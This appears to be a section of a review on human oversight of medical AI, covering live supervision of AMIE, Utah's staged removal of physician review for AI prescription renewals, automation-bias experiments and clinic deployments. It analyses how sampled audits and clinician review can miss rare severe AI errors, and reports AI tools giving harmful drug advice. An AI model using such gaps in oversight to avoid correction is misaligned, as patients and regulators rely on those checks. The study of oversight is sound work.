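Under live supervision, a clinician watches the AI's conversation as it happens and can stop it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE this way with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults at a primary care practice in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version gave patients possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician they were due to see received the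 transcript and a summary.

A physician followed each chat through a shared screen. The supervisors had instructions to stop it for any of four reasons:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, but they spoke up in three, either during the chat or at the end. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

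Eight weeks after each visit, physicians used the patient's record to establish the final diagnosis. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, it was on AMIE's list in 88 cases (90%), among the first three entries in 73 and at the top in 55. These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, because in 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis. The standard in those cases was the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list before the visit.

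Blinded raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in diagnostic quality or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues think this is partly because AMIE could not examine patients or read their records, so it had to consider more possibilities. AMIE's plans went only to the researchers, so the safety ratings describe potential harm.

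The treating clinicians did not always know what AMIE had told their patients. In 16 of the 60 visits for which they returned surveys, they said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand. The supervisor had watched the whole chat but was never the treating clinician.

This kind of supervision occupies a physician for the whole chat, and a second clinician still has to see the patient. Vedadi and colleagues describe a less labor-intensive compromise that the telehealth company Alan uses for its chatbot Mo. A general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. One doctor could presumably follow several chats this way, but a patient might act on a bad reply before the doctor reads it.

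### What zero stops in 100 can show

Suppose each conversation has a probability p of needing a stop, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no stops in 100 conversations is then (1 − p)^100. If p is 1%, this chance is 37%, so a run of 100 without a stop would be unremarkable. If p is 3%, it falls to just under 5%. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance is exactly 5%:

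(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 2.95%

If n conversations pass without an event, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/n. For the Boston result, that is about 3 stops per 100 conversations. To lower this limit to 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

The calculation also holds only if supervisors notice every conversation that should be stopped. If they notice only half, the bound on the share of such conversations doubles to about 6%. The researchers switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because replies had become slow. For either model alone, the bound is also about 6%.

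The bound applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. This removed most of the people likely to trigger the first stop criterion, harm to self or others. It also meant the study could not show whether the system sends emergencies to hospital, the most important test of a triage system. Brodeur and colleagues say this remains unstudied. The exclusions were reasonable for a first trial with real patients, but they would be hard to enforce for a chatbot open to the public. Even in Boston, two of the 114 people who started got past them and raised a pregnancy-related or mental health concern during the chat, because the reason recorded for their visit was not what they wanted to discuss.

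Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to test AMIE with claims from the internet or to push it for answers.

### Utah's staged removal of review

Utah plans to reduce physicians' review of Doctronic's prescription renewals in three phases, starting from full review. Fortune (2026) was therefore premature in January when it reported that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". According to the Utah Department of Commerce, each phase must show consistent safety before the next begins, and the last still includes random sampling.

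Accounts differ on the second phase, in which review takes place after the AI issues the prescription. Healthesystems describes a review of every decision for 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases. If reviewers found no serious errors in 1,000 reviews, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be about 0.3%. With only 10% as many reviews, it would be 3%.

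In every phase, the AI must pass a case to a physician if the case is clinically complex, falls outside the guidelines or involves conflicting information. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. The AI may renew prescriptions only for the 191 drugs on an approved list. It may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Patients must still see a physician at regular intervals, in person or remotely.

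The contract also changes who is accountable. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, if the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. A licensed person's name is still on the prescription, but it no longer means that they made the decision or will answer to the licensing authority for it. Doctronic takes full responsibility for its operations, and injured patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. But courts have not yet worked out who is liable, according to Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with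 a new role for AI*.

Fierce Healthcare describes the first five months' results, which came out in May. The table shows the percentages as counts per 1,000 requests, but the actual sample was small.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved | 22 |
| AI escalated, physician agreed | 193 |
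| AI escalated, physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians approved 97%. The higher figure is somewhat generous because the second physician saw only the renewals the first had not approved, so the second review could only add approvals. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, gives a better comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

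The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since commissioned an independent evaluation. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a recent kidney problem, both the AI and the physician could approve the wrong drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. The slides to the board include improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot. The state also removed one drug from the pilot's drug list.

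About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the office considered unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

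The Utah Department of Commerce set targets for a second company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000. It must also escalate immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. These targets do not apply to Doctronic, whose early results would have missed the 98% target even after the second review.

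Doctronic was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership, but the wider programme has moved faster. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two more companies, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had joined by October. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

### Reviewing every case or auditing a sample

The case against reviewing everything is that there aren't enough clinicians. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. It adds that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the AI's questions may be more thorough than what patients get now. Replacing consultations with reviews also saves limited time. If reviewing a g-AMIE case takes 60% as long as a consultation,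 a physician who did nothing else could handle only about two-thirds more patients than before. Faster reviews would raise that number but would probably catch fewer errors.

Physicians' groups want to keep the review. In June the American College of Physicians urged Utah's medical board to press for strong safeguards and preserve physician oversight. The best argument for their position is that a sample can easily miss rare, severe errors.

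Suppose 10 of 10,000 renewals contain a severe error, and a reviewer recognises half of the severe errors they see. Reviewing every renewal in advance would stop five of the ten on average. Auditing a random 10% afterwards would stop none and would find half an error on average. There is a 60% chance that the audit would find no severe errors, in which case the company could truthfully report a clean audit.

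An audit can still reveal common problems. A thousand audited renewals are enough to distinguish a 3% disagreement rate from a 10% rate, and the company can then correct the cause. But they are too few to distinguish a severe error rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. Even if Legion's system completed both review stages without a severe error, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound on its severe error rate of 3/1,250, or about 1 in 400.

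In the example, full review stops one severe error per 2,000 reviews, which take about 67 hours of a physician's time at two minutes each. By the same reasoning that sets an escalation threshold, full review is worthwhile if a severe error is more than 2,000 times as bad as the burden of one review. Most people would probably accept that burden to prevent a death, but perhaps not to prevent a few days of side effects, so whether full review is worthwhile can depend on the drug. Random sampling is easier to defend for a nasal spray than for a blood thinner, and much harder to defend for a chatbot that diagnoses new complaints.

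A company can also audit more renewals of risky drugs or more patients who take many medicines. Wu and colleagues suggest AI reviewers. A second model could read every case, rather than a sample, and send the doubtful ones to a clinician, but this would help only with errors the second model recognises. Reports of harm are another safeguard, and Utah requires Doctronic to pass on any it learns of. But a patient who has a stroke after months on an inadequate blood pressure drug may never connect the stroke with a renewal.

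A record of safe performance also applies only to the version of the system in use at the time. After a major update, it would be prudent to restore full review for a while, starting with the drugs that can cause the most harm.

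## Experiments with people using AI on prepared cases

Clinician review protects patients only if the clinician accepts the AI's good advice and rejects its bad advice. To test whether clinicians do this, researchers give them written cases and let some clinicians consult an AI. No patient is at risk, so the researchers can assign the AI at random and plant errors in its advice. In most of these experiments, clinicians do better with an AI than without, but rarely better than the AI alone.

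### Physicians with AI on the NOHARM cases

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians, mostly internists, family doctors and emergency physicians, work on the 100 original NOHARM cases. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, making 606 plans in all. They did two cases with internet search and medical references but no AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any tools they liked, including commercial medical AI. This crossover design compares each physician with themselves, so differences in skill largely cancel out. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and scored the plans with the same severity-weighted rubrics they used for AI systems.

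Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one without it (adjusted P < 0.05), although Wu and colleagues call the gains modest. The gap was larger when the researchers compared plans by whether the physician had actually used AI (P < 0.001). Even with AI, physicians scored below many AI systems working alone.

As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the larger gap does not measure the effect of using AI. Physicians were randomly assigned the cases on which they could use AI, but they chose whether to use it. Suppose 100 careful physicians score 70 and 100 hurried ones score 50, with or without AI. If 80 of the careful physicians and 30 of the hurried ones use AI, its users will average 64.5 and the others 54.4, a gap of about ten points that AI did not cause. The bias could also go the other way if physicians used AI mainly for the hardest cases.

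Comparing the assigned conditions avoids this problem, but it measures the effect of offering AI to physicians, some of whom ignore it. If the offer raised the average score by 4 points and only half the physicians used the AI, those who did would have gained about 8 points, assuming the offer made no difference to the rest. The benefit of using AI is therefore probably larger than this comparison suggests.

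Only 72 of the 101 physicians ever sent GPT-5.4 a message, and those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. Longer conversations did not lead to better plans. Physicians left many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, the combined plans would have outscored both their own plans and GPT-5.4's advice, so the plans and the advice each included useful things that the other lacked.

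NOHARM treats omissions strictly, which favours long lists and may explain part of this unused potential. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the physicians had nearly the same instructions as the AI systems, including a request for completeness.

### Two earlier trials with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

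In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh's group then tested 92 physicians' decisions about treatment and next steps, using five cases that revealed new information in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, a significant difference of 6.5 points after statistical adjustment. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it, but it gave only 25 answers, so the true difference could be several points in either direction.

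The two trials may disagree less than they seem to. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in diagnosis ran from −4 to 8 points, so a true gain of 6.5 points would fit the first trial too. The tasks also differ, in that a physician who has settled on a diagnosis has to abandon it to benefit from a better one, while a treatment plan has many parts, so a physician can add a suggestion without removing anything.

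Graders in the second trial also gave credit for good actions but did not deduct points for bad ones, which favoured answers that listed more actions. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the gain from 6.5 to 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes more on each case, but the gain was still 5.4 points after adjusting for time. In a separate rating of potential harm, 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of the others could have caused severe harm, so the better scores did not clearly mean safer plans. The NOHARM experiment is stronger evidence on safety because its score falls when a plan includes inappropriate actions, and AI still helped.

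### When a clinician adds to the AI

A clinician improves on an AI by correcting its errors, but can also reject its correct answers. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and d the share of its correct answers that the clinician wrongly rejects. Together they are right in a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × c of cases, which is better than the AI alone only if

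(1 − a) × c > a × d

If the AI is right 60% of the time and the clinician corrects half its errors, the clinician can reject up to a third of its correct answers before the pair does worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the limit falls to one in 18, so it is harder for a clinician to improve on a more accurate AI. This is consistent with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with people and AI, summarised by the medical reference company epocrates, which found that working together improved results where people were better than the model and worsened them where the model was better.

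In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a clinical retrieval system they built for skin diseases. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

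The counts in the paper imply that CORA itself was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians reached the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They would have got 36 more answers right by copying CORA every time.

| Task | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
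| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and next steps with GPT-4 (mean score) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Questions on skin disease with CORA (accuracy) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Copying the AI's answers would be a poor rule in general. The questions came from public benchmarks, which the model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions about recent case reports, CORA with a Llama 4 model scored 62.2%. The two formats are not directly comparable, but a physician's judgement can add more when the AI is less accurate. The physicians' gain is also slightly uncertain, because no comparison group reviewed the questions a second time without AI.

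Better-designed collaboration with AI may make clinicians more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed each case separately, then the AI wrote a synthesis that pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right 85% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. This made them about as accurate as the AI alone, but not clearly more accurate.

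### Planted errors

Researchers can test whether clinicians catch an AI's mistakes by deliberately adding errors to its recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received GPT-4o's original recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

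About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group whose ChatGPT answers included planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Only half of the first group's cases contained errors, so the drop in correct first diagnoses was probably about twice as large in those cases, or 29 points.

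Both groups had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether bad advice is worse than none. Part of the gap could be due to the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes the experiment with the most striking results, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. In ordinary work, users would probably stop trusting a product that was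 wrong this often, so the figures may overstate the problem.

Other experiments report much lower rates, partly because their counting methods differ. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. A trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found harmful adoption of wrong advice in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%.

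These totals include every reading in which the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. By the same measure, CORA led physicians to abandon a correct answer in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. But there were only 48 decisions in which the physician started out right and CORA was wrong, and physicians abandoned their correct answer in 35% of those. The lower percentage is useful for estimating how often a particular tool will mislead its users, but the higher one is a better measure of users' vigilance, because with a very accurate AI the lower percentage can be close to zero even if nobody checks the AI's work.

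### Explanations, citations and warnings

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that an AI's reasoning is wrong. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and scans. One group had no AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in place. The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.

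| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise errors. The last column supports that only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw just a diagnosis. Their higher accuracy may have come partly from GPT-4 getting one more case right in this format, and partly from their being more willing to accept correct advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning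 no longer had a significant advantage.

The danger of the list is more striking, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest it arises because five named options look complete, so physicians stop considering others. But GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and not always the same ones, so the exact percentages are uncertain. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

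Citations can also mislead physicians, though they are advertised as a safety feature of clinical retrieval systems. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether CORA's sources supported its answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. When physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they saw support in the sources and 34.0% if they did not. But when physicians were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 34.8% of the time if they saw support, compared with 92.0% if they did not.

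That last comparison covers only 48 decisions, and the study did not randomize citation quality, so a physician who already finds an answer convincing may judge its sources more generously. Sources were still a useful signal overall, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found support for its answer and 65.8% when they did not. But a wrong answer with a relevant-looking source is harder to reject than one with no support.

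Warnings about specific answers seem more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without warnings. Three of the six cases again contained planted errors. The warnings showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. Each accuracy rating was the average of ratings by three LLMs from different model families.

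Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Qazi and colleagues tested both parts together, so it is unclear which one helped. Other LLMs may also detect planted errors more easily than a model's natural mistakes, which they may share. If all three reviewers made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong answer and might check it less carefully than with no light.

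### Members of the public

Patients who consult a chatbot have less medical knowledge to judge its advice with. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to use an LLM or whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants read a scenario, then said what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

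The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in under 34.5%. The drop was smaller for choosing the right level of care, from 56.3% to under 44.2%. The comparison group, who used resources they already had, were significantly better than chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high, and about equally good at choosing the level of care.

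The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, well below their rate when given the full text of the case. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important facts, and only seven of those participants added more later. The models were also sometimes inconsistent. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

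The second loss, from about 69% to under 34.5%, came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct, so participants had to pick out the right one. Their final lists were hardly better, at 38.7% correct. A chatbot that clearly named the most dangerous possibility and said what to do about it might have reduced this loss.

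Neither exams nor simulations predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while their users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with LLMs that played patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and the two sets of results correlated only weakly. Any benchmark in which one LLM interviews another may therefore overstate how well real people would do.

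Companies have since replaced all three models, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones and real users. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested newer models on messages in a patient's voice, but no people wrote follow-up messages or acted on the replies. Newer chatbots may well recover more of the missing facts by asking questions, as in the Fitbit study, but it is not known whether people now take the right advice from the conversation. Another limitation is that the participants were imagining their symptoms. Real patients can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover, but they may also be frightened, in pain or confused.

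### What written cases leave out

Physicians in these experiments often had more time than a clinic allows. In the second GPT-4 trial, those with AI took over 13 minutes per case. Two extra minutes for each of 20 patients would add 40 minutes to a working day, and many doctors would presumably save time by checking less. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested the effect of time pressure. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements at about the same rate with and without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under pressure. With only 38 such reversals, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in the rate.

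A written case also gives the clinician and the AI the same facts. In a clinic, the doctor can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, feel a tender abdomen or remember how the patient looked last month. The AI has none of this information unless someone enters it. Doctors in a clinic may therefore catch errors that participants in these experiments had no way to notice, but they can also miss a finding that a written case would have included.

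Participants may be less careful than they would be at work, because accepting bad advice about an invented patient harms nobody. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care, checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it could miss a few copied errors. In the Kenyan clinics, also with real patients, clinicians adopted more than half of the harmful recommendations at least in part.

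Experiments on written cases usually end when the participant submits a diagnosis or plan. In practice, a doctor who forgets a blood test may order it when the patient comes back, or a pharmacist may question a dose. Other mistakes do more harm over time, such as a wrong diagnosis that stays in the record and misleads the next clinician. Raters can estimate which mistakes would matter, but they cannot observe whether anyone would have corrected them in time.

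## Studies of AI tools in working clinics

In a working clinic, the AI reads records that nobody has cleaned up, and a clinician who is running late can ignore its recommendations. Studies in live care can detect both problems, but most measure decisions, errors or use of the tool, so they can't show whether patients end up healthier.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the illness higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In 2021, researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for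 nearly one in five patients, and only about 12% of its alerts were correct.

Much of the gap came from timing. Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis as clinicians recognised it, and the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a high score after that point adds little. The Michigan team removed alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that AUCs at other hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

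In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. It outperformed the first version at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. At these settings, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many alarms.

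The 60% figure overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model flags in advance. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour until a blood count comes back, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model would flag in advance only about 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis there. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

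### AI Consult's first version

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Sivanathan and colleagues cite harmful-advice figures from these clinics. Most patients there see clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. In February 2024, Penda added an LLM tool called AI Consult to its health-record software. A clinician pressed a button during the visit and chose a type of feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read the record, without the patient's name, and replied in a text box, and the clinician could use or ignore the reply.

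For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked the system for its fullest type of feedback. The reviewers judged the advice wholly or mostly in line with local guidelines in 99% of visits. But in 115 visits (7.8%), it included a recommendation that could actively harm the patient, most often an inappropriate drug.

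Only 14 replies failed the guideline question, so at least 101 of the 115 replies with harmful advice passed it. A reply several paragraphs long can follow the guidelines in most respects and still suggest the wrong antibiotic.

Invented or inaccurate content was rarer, at 3.4%, and some of it arose because GPT-4o did not account for local usage and conditions. It read "FGC", the clinicians' abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also called a blood oxygen level of 95% abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

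Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 visits and partly in 42, a total of 58%. (Sivanathan and colleagues' figure of 59% seems to come from adding two rounded percentages.) They accepted helpful advice much less often. Reviewers had safety concerns about the clinician's initial notes in 547 visits, and the AI's advice reduced the risk in 118 of these, or 22%. In 362 visits, the clinician kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

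Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on beneficial guidance. Part of this difference may arise because clinicians can "adopt" some harmful guidance by doing nothing, whereas accepting a correction means changing the plan. When the researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had flagged as major concerns, most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. They re-examined only the major concerns, so it is unclear how much of the difference omissions explain. An AI that endorses a mistake can still do harm, because it may make the clinician more confident in it.

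*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team had earlier checked 100 of the tool's replies and found none harmful. OpenAI repeats that result in its account of the project. If 7.8% of replies contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 3,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. Penda's team gave each reply one overall mark from 1 to 5, and a good reply with one bad suggestion could easily have received a 4.

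### Alerts in three colours

Clinicians used the first version in fewer than half of their consultations over those three months. Since January 2025, AI Consult has run automatically rather than on request. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs) and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far to the LLM. The prompt also contains a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of problems that warrant each colour of alert. After some early delays, responses took less than three seconds on average.

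| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which they can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which they must acknowledge before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the plan or keep it. If they change it, the AI checks the record again, and the colour usually improves. Penda therefore tracks how many visits clinicians leave "in red", meaning the last check of at least one part of the record was still red.

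Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also had difficulty setting the alert threshold. Early prompts gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history so often that Penda had to accept less complete histories.

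### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the new version in 15 of the clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinical officers access to it. For the others, the software ran silently so the researchers could see which alerts those officers would have received. The study's headline total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579.

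The researchers asked 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians read the notes without knowing which clinicians had the AI or that the study was about AI. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers the main study period, from March onwards. Its error rates are calculated from the effects that Korom and colleagues report. Kappa measures agreement between two physicians on whether the same visit contained an error.

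| Part of the visit | Error rate without AI | Error rate with AI | Relative reduction | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 0.26 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 0.22 |

Clinicians made one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. The result for tests was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics.

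UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* praises how Penda introduced the tool but warns that the reductions may be inflated, because the baseline error rates were unusually high and the method for measuring diagnostic errors was non-standard. More than half of ordinary visits were rated as including a treatment error, and the physicians often disagreed about which ones.

Random disagreement between physicians can't explain the result, though, because it affects both groups and tends to hide a real difference. A bias in favour of one group would be more serious, and the notes are a likely source. AI Consult led clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. A physician who sees only the notes may assume that the clinician never asked a question if its answer isn't recorded. Clinicians with AI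 may therefore have made fewer errors, recorded more of what they did, or both.

Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. The models' ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors (22% and 19%) than the physicians' ratings did. The researchers acknowledge that this could be because an LLM had already been checking one group's notes.

OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. All but one of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI or for Penda, which developed the tool. Blinding makes it hard for such interests to affect individual ratings, but they could still affect the choice of what to measure.

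The reductions also depended on a management campaign. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which was not statistically significant, and clinicians were leaving many visits in red. Penda responded with weekly coaching from colleagues and told each clinician how they ranked on red alerts. The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. A clinic that only switches on the software would probably see a smaller effect. Since Penda aimed the campaign at clinicians with AI, some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention.

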